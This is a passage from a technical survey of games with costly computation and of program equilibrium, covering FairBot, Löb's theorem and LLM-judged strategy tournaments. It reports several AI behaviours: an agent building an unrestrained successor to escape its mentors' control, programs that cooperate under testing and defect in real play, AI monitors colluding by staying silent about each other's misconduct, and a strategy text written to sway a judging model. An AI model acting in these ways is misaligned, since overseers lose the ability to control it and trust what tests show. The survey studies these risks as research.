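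Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor, or better, in almost all cycles. The number of exceptions in the first T cycles grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). The share of cycles that mentors control falls slowly to zero. With γ = 0.9, the schedule for random handovers gives mentors about a fifth of the cycles around cycle one million and about 3% around cycle one billion.

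The two guarantees are in tension. Each additional bit in the description of an event doubles the required L, so an event that takes 100 bits to describe needs an L of at least 10^30, even without the constant C. The bound on how often the agent hands over control for safety grows in proportion to L, and for this L it exceeds 10^31 cycles. In practice, the agent might leave almost everything to its mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen write that experiments will have to show whether a suitable balance exists for real tasks.

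The proofs also assume that the agent's prior includes the true environment and that the mentors never cause the catastrophe, even when they take over in a situation that another policy created. The agent is uncomputable, like AIXI. It cannot tell good novelty from bad, so it may never attempt a feat that is easy to describe and beyond its mentors.

Ebtekar and Cohen also point out that, because the agent is part of its environment, it might build a successor without the handcuffs. The agent plans as if no mentor will ever override it, much as Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent plans as if its policy could never change, so it has little reason to resist the mentors. But a mentor who took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

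## Games in which players pay for computation

In the temperature game, a robot does worse by thinking hard because its opponent measures the heat of its computer. Standard game theory excludes this effect because it assumes that every player finds a best response, however much calculation this takes, and that calculating does not reduce the player's payoff.

Economists began to drop the assumption that computation is unlimited and free in the 1980s. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) distinguishes limiting a player's computation, as Abraham Neyman did in 1985, from charging for it, as Ariel Rubinstein did in 1986. Both modelled players as finite automata, which are much simpler than Turing machines. Halpern and Pass later extended Rubinstein's approach to players modelled as Turing machines.

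### Automata that cannot count the rounds

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and starts in one of them. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move then determines the next state. An automaton's size is its number of states. "Always defect" needs only one state. Tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, needs two, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

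A player without such limits can choose from far more strategies. *Computer Science and Game Theory* gives the number of strategies in an n-round Prisoner's Dilemma as 2^(2^n − 1), which is 128 for three rounds. Neyman remarks in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that for a hundred rounds the number has more digits than all the world's books have letters.

Players with unlimited computation defect in every round of a Prisoner's Dilemma of known length, by backward induction. The argument starts from the last round, so it fails if no available strategy can identify that round. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) illustrates this with a game whose payoffs are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 4 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. Cooperation is an equilibrium of this game if both players are automata with at least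 two states but fewer states than there are rounds.

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and both players use tit for tat, so each earns 300. A player could earn 301 by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last. Until then the opponent always cooperates, so the player's automaton receives the same input every round. If it returns to an earlier state before defecting, it repeats the same loop of cooperating states for the rest of the game and never defects. It therefore needs 100 states, 99 that cooperate and one that defects. Defecting earlier gains 1 immediately but loses at least 2 in the next round, and defecting again in the last round does not make up the difference.

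The exact limit depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector gets 5 instead of 4, an automaton can defect in rounds 50 and 100. It gains 2 each time and loses 3 in round 51, when it cooperates while tit for tat retaliates, so it finishes with 301. It needs only 50 states because it goes through the same 50 twice.

Neyman's own theorem, from *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), covers much larger automata. For any whole number k and a sufficiently long game of T rounds, if both automata have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, some equilibrium gives each player an average payoff within 1/k of the payoff for mutual cooperation. If a thousand rounds is long enough for the theorem to apply with k = 3, the automata can have between ten and a billion states, and some equilibrium gives each player an average of at least 2.67 per round.

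An automaton with a billion states can easily count to a thousand, so in these equilibria its memory has to be filled with something else. Halpern and Pass explain that the players make random moves for a while and must remember them. Remembering 20 random moves takes about a million states, since there are 2^20 possible sequences. The states that store the sequence are not available for counting rounds.

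Neyman shows that if the number of states in the players' automata grows exponentially with the number of rounds, at a high enough rate, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as for unlimited players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means defection throughout. A limit below exponential size can change the equilibrium payoffs even if it applies to only one player. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* proves that, in a long game with such a limit, nearly every payoff that both players prefer to what they could secure alone is close to an equilibrium payoff. These payoffs include those from cooperation but also many worse ones, so the theorem does not imply that players with limited memory will cooperate.

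Neyman's survey also covers games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. An automaton with m states can pick a random sequence of m moves and repeat it forever. To exploit the repetition, the opponent has to remember which of the 2^m sequences it is facing. Elchanan Ben-Porath proved that a larger automaton gains almost nothing in the long run unless its size is exponential in m. With more than about 2^m states, it can eventually win nearly every round.

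### A preference for simple automata

Neyman's players can use any number of states up to the limit without penalty. In Rubinstein's *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1986), players want the highest average payoff in an infinitely repeated game and, among the automata that achieve it, the one with the fewest states. Even this slight preference for simplicity undermines tit for tat. When both players use it, neither ever enters the defecting state, so each can get the same payoff with a smaller automaton that always cooperates. But the opponent's best response to that automaton is to defect.

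Rubinstein requires each player's automaton to be optimal at every stage of the game, and shows that cooperation cannot be the outcome. Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, require only that neither player would prefer to have chosen a different automaton at the start. They find that in the Prisoner's Dilemma and some other symmetric two-by-two games, every equilibrium payoff lies on one of the diagonals of the payoff matrix. The payoffs on the diagonal from mutual cooperation to mutual defection are always attainable.

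Cooperation is possible under the weaker requirement because players can use their defecting state at the beginning. In the game where a lone defector receives 4, suppose each player uses an automaton that starts by defecting and switches to cooperation once the opponent also defects. It then cooperates until the opponent defects, when it returns to its starting state. Two such automata defect once and then cooperate forever, for an average payoff of 3. Neither player can do as well with a one-state automaton, because unconditional cooperation averages 0 against this opponent and unconditional defection averages 2.5. Under Rubinstein's stricter requirement, however, each player would delete the defecting state after the first round.

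### Machine games

In Halpern and Pass's machine games, the charge for computation can depend on what a machine does with a particular input. A game works as follows:

1. Each player i chooses a Turing machine M_i.
2. Chance gives each player a type t_i, which is a string of bits containing that player's private information. All players know the probabilities of the types.
3. Each machine reads its player's type and, if it randomises, a series of coin flips r_i. It then outputs an action a_i.
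4. A complexity function assigns this run a number c_i = C_i(M_i, t_i, r_i).
5. Player i receives the utility u_i(t, a, c), where t, a and c list the types, actions and complexities of all the players.

The complexity can represent running time, memory, the length of the program, or the difficulty of finding it. Since u_i depends on everyone's complexity, the model can describe a player whose only goal is to have a faster machine than a rival. Nash equilibrium keeps its usual definition, with machines as the strategies. As in bounded optimality, players choose programs instead of actions, but here the best program depends on which programs the other players choose.

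Halpern and Pass's first example has only one player, who receives a random odd number between 2^100 and 2^101 and has to say whether it is prime. A correct answer is worth 2 and a wrong one −1,000, but the player can also pass, which is worth 1. Machines that take less than 2 units of time run for free, and slower ones cost 2. Giving a fixed answer takes 1 unit, while testing any number of this size takes longer than 2. About 2.9% of odd numbers in this range are prime, which gives the following expected utilities:

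| Machine | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Always pass | 1 |
| Test the number and answer correctly | 0 |
| Always answer "composite" | about −27 |
| Always answer "prime" | about −971 |

Passing is therefore the best choice. If computation were free, testing would be worth 2, and under standard theory it would be the best choice for numbers of any size.

This example also breaks the rule of ordinary game theory that a strategy which is best before a player learns their type is still best afterwards. If the number is prime, the best machine for it answers "prime" without calculating anything, and earns 2. But a player can deliberately choose this machine only if they already know that the number is prime. Halpern and Pass avoid this problem by treating primality as an uncertain state of the world, to which the player assigns a probability. This is the logical uncertainty that logical induction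 addresses, but machine games take the probabilities as given.

### When equilibria exist

John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if players may randomise. Halpern and Pass use rock-paper-scissors to show that this result no longer holds when players lose extra points for randomising. A win is worth 1 point, a loss −1 and a draw 0. A player loses 1 point for using a machine that always makes the same move and 2 points for using one that randomises.

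In the usual equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, each player picks each move with probability one third. Each breaks even on average but is charged 2, for a utility of −2. A player who switches to always playing rock still breaks even on average but is charged only 1, for a utility of −1. More generally, the average result of any randomising machine is a mixture of the results of rock, paper and scissors, so the best of the three does at least as well and has a smaller charge. So neither player randomises in equilibrium. But if both make fixed moves, at least one of them can do better by switching to the move that beats the other's, so the game has no equilibrium.

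Equilibria can disappear even without a direct charge for randomness. Suppose the first 10,000 steps are free and a machine can only toss fair coins. After T tosses, every probability is a whole number divided by 2^T, which never equals one third. The machine can get exact thirds by tossing twice, assigning rock, paper and scissors to three of the four results, and trying again after two tails, but it may then run past the free steps. If it instead plays rock after 10,000 tails in a row, the bias is about one part in 10^3010. The players then have an approximate equilibrium, in which neither can gain more than a tiny amount by switching strategies.

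Halpern and Pass prove that an exact equilibrium exists if randomising is free, even if other computation has a cost. Their theorem assumes that there are finitely many types and that players choose among finitely many deterministic machines or randomise over them. Each machine then counts as one move in an ordinary finite game, with the cost of running it already subtracted from the payoff, so Nash's theorem applies. In rock-paper-scissors, every machine would cost 1, and if both players randomised equally, neither would gain by changing strategy.

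The proof also has to show that a Turing machine can produce the required probabilities, which may be irrational. If a computer can calculate the game's payoffs and type probabilities to any precision, then some equilibrium has probabilities that a computer can also calculate to any precision. A machine can then generate a random number between 0 and 1 digit by digit, until the digits determine which action's interval the number falls in.

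Costly computation also undermines the revelation principle, which economists use to design auctions and other mechanisms. Under this principle, whatever players can achieve in equilibrium through a mediator, they can also achieve by truthfully telling a suitable mediator their entire type. Suppose each of two players has a 1,000-bit number as their type, and the two numbers are either identical or agree in at most 10 places. The players are paid for working out whether the numbers match, but only if each sends fewer than 12 bits. Sending the first 11 bits is enough, because different numbers cannot agree in all 11 places. Sending the whole number forfeits the payment, so no mediator can make full disclosure an equilibrium.

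### Tit for tat with a charge for memory

Halpern and Pass find Neyman's explanation unconvincing as an account of human cooperation, because its equilibria use complicated strategies and large automata. In their version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player's machine receives the opponent's previous move as input, so tit for tat needs no memory. Using a machine with memory lowers a player's utility by at least α. In each round, both players get 3 if they cooperate and −3 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets −5. Payoffs in round m are multiplied by δ^m, with δ between 0.5 and 1.

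Before the penalty for memory is counted, the best reply to tit for tat is still to cooperate until the last round, N, and then defect. This gains 2δ^N, but the machine has to remember the round number, which carries a penalty of α. If the game lasts more than two rounds and α is at least 2δ^N, the gain does not exceed the penalty, and tit for tat by both players is an equilibrium. With δ = 0.9 and 50 rounds, the gain is about 0.01 out of a total payoff of about 27, so a very small penalty is enough. In a five-round game, the penalty would have to be at least 1.18.

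A machine without memory could also defect at random, but it cannot save its defections for the last round, and each earlier defection loses more than it gains. If only one player pays for memory, that player uses tit for tat, and the other cooperates until the last round and then defects.

This explanation is much simpler than Neyman's, but it relies on discounting to make the last round nearly worthless. Without discounting, the cost of memory must grow without limit as the game gets longer. Constant defection needs no memory either and remains an equilibrium, so the model again shows only that cooperation is possible. Halpern and Pass suggest testing the explanation by showing players a counter of the remaining rounds, like the lap counters used in competitive swimming. If people then behave differently, remembering the round number was probably costly for them.

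### What costly thinking explains about individual choice

In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, Halpern and Pass (2011) apply the same framework to a single decision maker and use it to explain several habits that psychologists usually describe as biases.

People often give too much weight to early evidence and ignore what comes later. Suppose someone has to guess a hidden bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. They can read a series of signals, each correct with probability 0.7, and follow the majority. A correct guess adds 1 to their score, and each signal they read subtracts 0.02.

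| Signals read | Chance of a correct guess | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.680 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.724 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.737 |
| 7 | 0.874 | 0.734 |

A person who decides in advance how many signals to read does best to read five and ignore the rest. The order of the signals then matters, even though they are all equally reliable.

The computational effort of processing evidence can also make two people's opinions diverge when they are given the same evidence. Suppose they start with slightly different opinions, and each stops reading once sufficiently confident. If the early evidence favours one side and the later evidence favours the other more strongly, one person may stop early while the other reads on and reaches the opposite conclusion.

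The cost of analysis can also explain why people stay with what they have. When Harvard University offered its professors new health plans, those already enrolled chose the new options much less often than newcomers did. An enrolled professor knows the current plan from experience, and if it is good enough, studying the alternatives may not be worth the trouble. A newcomer has to study some plan. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser, who reported the pattern, had already suggested this explanation. They also found that the bias toward the current choice is sometimes stronger when there are more alternatives. Halpern and Pass can reproduce this effect too if they assume that the cost of starting the analysis rises with the number of options.

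The framework also gives a value to information that only saves computation. Suppose a safe contains a secret worth $1,000,000, its combination has 40 binary digits, and there is time to try 2^20 combinations. The chance of opening it is 2^20/2^40, or about one in a million, so the attempt is worth about $1. Learning the first 20 digits leaves 2^20 combinations, which can all be tried in the time available, so the attempt is then worth the full $1,000,000. The standard calculation of the value of information ignores computing time, and it gives these digits a value of zero because they contain no information about the secret itself.

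### Who sets the cost?

The main weakness of machine games as a theory of behaviour is that the modeller is free to choose the complexity function. Halpern and Pass themselves point out that they can make any computable set of strategies an equilibrium by choosing a function that penalises every other strategy heavily enough. The theory can therefore fit any behaviour, so it does not explain why people behave as they do.

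They reply that people do keep using strategies they know to be inferior because switching takes effort, so a switching cost describes something real. They also argue that specific assumptions, such as a cost for using memory or randomness, do restrict behaviour, even though the general framework does not. Designers can also use the framework. For example, a cryptographer can publish a protocol as a program that users run without extra effort, while anyone who wants to deviate has to write another. If the effort of writing it outweighs the gain from deviating, following the protocol is an equilibrium.

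The reply is more convincing for design than for psychology. Designers can often estimate how much work a deviation would take, but Halpern and Pass did not measure the costs in their psychological examples and claim only a qualitative match with observed behaviour. A charge for memory would explain more if researchers estimated it in one game and then used it to predict behaviour in another. Halpern and Pass propose experiments to measure the cost of computation in games such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

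### The cost of finding an equilibrium

In machine games, running a machine lowers a player's utility, but working out which machine is best does not, because players already know how every machine performs. Results about ordinary games suggest that finding the best machine can be very hard.

Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 2006 that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng showed that this holds even for two players. PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. The standard example is a huge network of one-way roads in which each junction has at most one road in and one road out. Given a junction with a road out but none in, the task is to find another junction with only one road. There must be one, because the route from the first junction can never return to a junction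 it has already passed and the network is finite. But following that route may take exponentially many steps.

"Complete" means that a fast method for finding equilibria would also solve every other problem in the class quickly. Nobody has found such a method or ruled one out, but most complexity theorists doubt that one exists. With three or more players, the theorem concerns very close approximations, because the exact probabilities may be irrational numbers.

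This is a problem for anyone who uses Nash equilibrium to predict behaviour. Players might reach an equilibrium by calculation, trial and error or bargaining, but if any of these processes always worked quickly, a computer could find equilibria quickly by imitating it. If no fast method exists, players in some games will take an impractically long time to reach an equilibrium. The result concerns the hardest games, however. Equilibria are easy to find in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as rock-paper-scissors. Approximate equilibria can also be much simpler than exact ones. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that every finite game has an approximate equilibrium in which each player randomises over relatively few actions.

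Machine games are also difficult because they can have so many moves. In Halpern and Pass's existence proof, every available machine is a move, so a player who can choose any 100-bit program has 2^100 moves, too many to list. Halpern and Pass suggest starting each player with a few machines whose behaviour and running time they understand. One of these machines would "think", producing new machines or better estimates of the existing ones, and the player would pay for its use. The player could stop thinking and act once the machines found so far seemed good enough.

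## Games between programs that read each other's code

When players choose programs that can read each other's code, even a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once has equilibria in which both players cooperate. Players in a machine game also choose programs, but those programs cannot read one another.

### Cooperation between exact copies

In Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a program to a shared computer. Each program can read the text of both programs before choosing a move. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players' strategies are the programs they submit.

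For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tennenholtz has both players submit the same short program, which cooperates if the two programs are identical and defects otherwise. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the deviator gets at most 1, so the pair is an equilibrium. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot and note that J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee had described it earlier.

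Tennenholtz also proves a more general result. In any game, each player can secure a certain payoff however the others play, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Any payoffs that the players can reach by choosing moves, or by randomising independently, are the payoffs of some program equilibrium if every player gets at least the payoff they can secure. For example, suppose Column always cooperates and Row cooperates half the time, so that Row expects 4 and Column 1.5. Both can submit the same program, which contains these instructions and defects if the other program's text is different. Column would prefer 3, but if it submitted any other program, Row's program would defect and Column would get at most 1. Lance Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* proves a similar theorem for a kind of machine game in which players' payoffs shrink as their programs take longer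 to run.

CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it defects against a version that contains one extra comment or is written in another programming language. Players must therefore agree on the exact text in advance, and two groups that choose different texts will always defect against each other. A program could carry a list of approved opponents, but someone would have to choose them beforehand.

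A more flexible program might run its opponent's code to see what the opponent will do. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another one and neither program ever finishes. Barasz and colleagues instead use programs that look for proofs about what their opponents will do.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Their program FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. The proof must be in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express statements about programs because programs and proofs can be coded as numbers. As long as everything PA proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no opponent can exploit it.

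Two FairBots cooperate when they play each other, provided their proof searches can run long enough. This outcome is harder to see because each program's move depends on what it can prove about the other's, so one would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen. All of them either gave the wrong answer at first or defended the right one with an invalid argument.

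The two FairBots in fact cooperate, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □P stand for "PA has a proof of P". Löb's theorem is:

if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can prove P itself. Surprisingly, even a reliable proof system cannot establish this implication for every statement. For example, suppose the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture, is false. If PA could prove "if the Riemann Hypothesis is provable, then it is true", it could also prove the false hypothesis, and so would be unreliable. The same limit causes the difficulty that Fallenstein and Soares found for self-improving agents, which cannot establish that their successors' proofs are trustworthy.

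The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P", written □L → P. Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists. The proof assumes that PA proves □P → P.

1. If L is provable, then □L → P is provable, because the two are equivalent.
2. If L is provable, then □L is provable too, because PA can check the proof of L.
3. Putting these together, if L is provable, then P is provable. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □L → □P.
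4. By the assumption, □P implies P, so PA proves □L → P.
5. This is equivalent to L, so PA has now proved L. It can therefore prove □L, and with step 4 it proves P.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Barasz and colleagues credit Vladimir Slepnev with the first proof that FairBots cooperate with each other. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. The two programs need not have the same source code.

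1. FairBot 2 cooperates if A is provable, so □A → B. For the same reason, □B → A. PA can prove both facts by examining the code.
2. If A and B are both provable, they are therefore both true.
3. A proof of "A and B" also provides a proof of A and a proof of B. Hence □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
5. Each FairBot therefore has a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

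It is an equilibrium for both players to submit FairBot. A player facing FairBot can never get 5, because FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it. The highest available payoff is 3, which the player already gets by submitting FairBot.

Mutual defection would also have been consistent with how FairBot treats its opponents. Two FairBots cooperate because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study CupodBot, which has the opposite rule, "cooperate unless there is a proof of defection". Two CupodBots defect against each other, by the same argument with cooperation and defection swapped, even though their rule sounds more generous.

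A FairBot cannot do better by defecting at the last moment, when its opponent has already finished its search and can no longer react. The player chooses which program to submit, and no program gets 5 against FairBot. Critch considers two FairBots on separate computers that print their moves at the same time. Changing one printed move would have no physical effect on the other, but a program that made this change would not be FairBot. Its opponent would have read different code and found no proof of cooperation.

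### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious defect, because defecting would bring 5 instead of 3. They therefore propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if both of the following exist:

- a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot
- a proof in a stronger system, PA+1, that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects

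| Opponent | Provably cooperates with PrudentBot? | Provably defects against DefectBot? | PrudentBot's move | PrudentBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | yes | yes | cooperate | 3 |
| Another PrudentBot | yes | yes | cooperate | 3 |
| CooperateBot | yes | no | defect | 5 |
| DefectBot | no | yes | defect | 1 |

PrudentBot needs the stronger system because some opponents defect only when they fail to find a proof. FairBot, for example, defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so showing that PA lacks this proof requires assuming that PA is consistent. Gödel showed that PA cannot prove its own consistency, but PA+1 includes it as an axiom. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it could no longer cooperate with a copy of itself.

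PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot exactly when there is a proof that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot. FairBot likewise cooperates exactly when there is a proof that PrudentBot cooperates with it, so Löb's theorem applies as it does to two FairBots.

The program must also check how its opponent treats a third program. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a program of this general type looks only at how its opponent treats the program itself, it cannot cooperate with FairBot without also cooperating with CooperateBot. They did not find a satisfactory definition of the best program. For any program, someone can write an opponent that defects against that exact text and cooperates with all others, so no program does best against every opponent.

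### How long a finite search has to be

No computer can run FairBot as defined above, because against DefectBot it would search forever for a proof that does not exist. A practical version, FairBot_k, tries every proof of up to k symbols and defects if it finds none. Löb's theorem does not guarantee that the proof of cooperation is short enough for this search, so Critch proved a bounded version of the theorem.

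Let □_n P mean that P has a proof of at most n symbols, and let P(k) be a statement about a number k. Critch's theorem assumes that the proof system can prove

□_f(k) P(k) → P(k) for every k.

If the permitted proof length f(k) grows fast enough, there is a threshold K such that the system proves P(k) for every k above K. For two copies of FairBot_k, P(k) is the statement that they cooperate, and f(k) is k. The assumption follows from the code, so the two programs cooperate whenever k is above K.

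How fast f must grow depends on two things. A proof about FairBot_k must write out k, which takes about log₂ k binary digits. The argument must also turn a proof of a statement into a proof that this proof exists, as in step 2 of Löb's argument, and the new proof may be longer. Critch writes E(n) for a bound on the new proof's length when the original has n symbols. The permitted length f(k) must eventually exceed any constant multiple of E(c × log₂ k), for any constant c. He expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in a well-designed system, in which case f only has to grow faster than log₂ k.

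A limit of k symbols easily meets this condition. For k = 10^100, log₂ k is about 332, so the proof of cooperation needs some fixed multiple of 332 symbols, and the search allows proofs of up to 10^100 symbols. Cooperation follows whenever k exceeds the threshold K, but Critch does not calculate K or the multiple, so we don't know whether K is a thousand symbols or a trillion.

The theorem also covers two programs with different texts and different limits, provided each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other cooperates. Each must also allow extra symbols for a longer opponent. If E is proportional to proof length, 7ℓ² extra symbols are enough for an opponent with ℓ symbols of code, or seven million for an opponent with 1,000 symbols.

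A longer search also takes much more computation. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are about 10^1301 strings of 1,000 symbols to check. FairBot_k is therefore computable but intractable, like AIXItl. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) work out what such programs would do by proving theorems about them instead of running them. They checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. Language models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean code.

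One of their theorems determines what happens when FairBot_k meets a CupodBot with the same limit, an open problem from the 2022 paper by Critch and his colleagues. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same exchange turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves when they play each other. FairBot_k never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the value of k.

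Finite searches also create a new problem for programs like PrudentBot, which need to prove that an opponent's search fails. Duclaux and colleagues illustrate it with a program that looks for a proof of up to k symbols that it will defect against itself. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. It cannot find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false. It therefore defects, but no proof of k symbols or fewer can show this. A proof that a search has failed can thus be longer than any proof the search considered. For some pairs of programs, the outcome depends on an unsolved problem about how long such proofs must be.

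### Simulation without endless regress

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposes a program that runs its opponent's code but avoids an endless chain of simulations. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without running the opponent's code. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's simulated move.

When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a probability ε of ending the chain with a cooperative move. Every program in the chain then copies that move, so both players cooperate. With ε = 0.05, the chain contains 20 runs on average. Running the chain takes far less time than a proof search, and it doesn't matter how the opponent's code is written as long as it can be run.

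Unlike FairBot, this program can occasionally be exploited. It cooperates with DefectBot 5% of the time, so DefectBot's expected payoff is 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, much less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. With these payoffs, submitting the program is an equilibrium for any ε up to one third. Like FairBot, the program cooperates with CooperateBot.

In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain that the chain of simulations works like a repeated game. Copying the simulated move corresponds to tit for tat, and ε corresponds to the chance that the game ends after each round. The method fails with three players because each program then has two opponents to simulate. With ε = 0.05, each run starts 1.9 new runs on average. After ten levels there are about 600 runs on average, and the process may never end.

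### Hidden code and competing equilibria

All of these programs need access to code that players normally keep private, and a guarantee that the code they read is the code that will run. In Tennenholtz's model, the shared computer provides this guarantee. Critch and his colleagues argue that such openness is becoming more common, since programs can read each other's source code and companies can read each other's bylaws. But bylaws do not determine what a company will do the way a program determines its output.

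A program can have access to another program's code and still not understand it. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which the programs received each other's source code. The top three ignored the code and played at random. Deliberately obscure code does not help a program exploit FairBot, because FairBot defects if it cannot prove that its opponent will cooperate. However, this rule may also cause two programs that would otherwise have cooperated to defect.

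Disguise is a greater danger when a program has only partial information about its opponent. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program probabilities for which program it is facing. They prove that if players can change their moves without changing what their opponents observe, the equilibria have the same outcomes as in the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. For example, suppose each player can test the other's program on certain inputs but cannot see its code. A program that recognises the tests can cooperate during them and defect in the real game, so passing the tests is no evidence that it will cooperate.

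Players may not reach a cooperative equilibrium even with full access to each other's code. If everyone else submits DefectBot, no program does better than DefectBot. Tennenholtz's theorem also allows equilibria with very unequal payoffs, and it does not predict which equilibrium players will choose.

Duclaux and colleagues examined this question for a set of eight programs, including FairBot_k, CupodBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot. In their version of the game, mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection 0. The equilibria form three groups: those with full cooperation, those with full defection, and a single equilibrium with random choices that pays each player 1.5. The researchers then simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. Every starting population they sampled reached full cooperation. With a larger set of ten programs, 97.5% did.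 These results favour cooperation, but they depend on which programs the researchers included.

In further experiments, programs generally cooperated more when given more information about one another. Duclaux and colleagues consider this undesirable in some settings. For example, if one AI system is supposed to report another's misconduct, cooperating would mean staying silent. They therefore suggest limiting what such systems can learn about one another.

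### Language models as players and judges

Large language models can read and write code without constructing formal proofs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, began by testing how well the models understand other players' programs. The models read 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a program that always cooperates. With the comments removed and the programs' names disguised, OpenAI's o4-mini was the most accurate, at 88%. Its accuracy was still 84% when the researchers also replaced every variable name with meaningless text.

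The researchers then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. In each of a match's ten stages, both copies saw the opponent's previous program and the results so far, then wrote a Python program. The two programs, which could read each other's current code, played ten rounds of a game. The researchers instructed some copies only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to use deception where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times.

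The deceptive players did not do much better than their opponents, and they exploited the cooperative players only moderately. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to calculate which type would spread in a population. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of either cooperative or deceptive players was stable. In a second game, where players move around a grid and can take each other's coins, the simple payoff maximisers took over the whole population.

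This is weak evidence for program equilibrium. The programs used their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and came to resemble tit for tat, which depends only on the opponent's past moves. Since every match had repeated rounds, cooperation could arise even if the programs ignored each other's code. A game played only once would be a better test.

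Glass's experiment has no repeated rounds, and its strategies are short documents in ordinary English instead of programs. One player, the dictator, either splits a sum of 60 equally or takes all of it. The dictator's strategy can depend on the text of the recipient's strategy. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both documents and determines what the dictator's strategy requires. Each of the nine strategies acts as dictator towards all nine, including itself. Utility is the natural logarithm of 1 plus the amount received, so the recipient gains about five times as much utility from an equal split as the dictator loses.

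| Strategy | Rule | Gave a share to | Received a share from | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | share if the recipient would share with this strategy | 8 | 8 | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | share with cooperators, but not with those who share unconditionally | 3 | 7 | 59.0 |
| Generous | always share | 9 | 5 | 48.1 |
| Selfish | always take | 0 | 1 | 40.4 |

Mirror is similar to FairBot. When two copies of either program play each other, sharing and taking are both consistent with its rule. Claude decided that two Mirrors would share. The decision depended on how Claude interpreted the text, not on Löb's theorem, and another model could interpret the text differently.

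Cooperation coalition punishes unconditional cooperators, as PrudentBot does, and Glass gives a reason for doing so. When no selfish players are present, unconditional cooperators do as well as conditional ones, so they can become common. Selfish players who arrive later can then exploit them. But the punishment also kept Cooperation coalition from cooperating with Chivalry, a strategy that treats each recipient as that recipient would treat an unconditional cooperator. The two took everything from each other, although each was willing to share with Mirror.

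Unlike CliqueBot, a language model can recognise a cooperative strategy in any wording, but it can also be misled. After *The Open Strategy Dictator Game* announced the game, a reader objected that the best entry might be a text designed to make the model favour whoever wrote it, whatever the opponent's strategy. FairBot cannot be persuaded in this way because it accepts only a valid proof.

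## Universal agents that must predict each other

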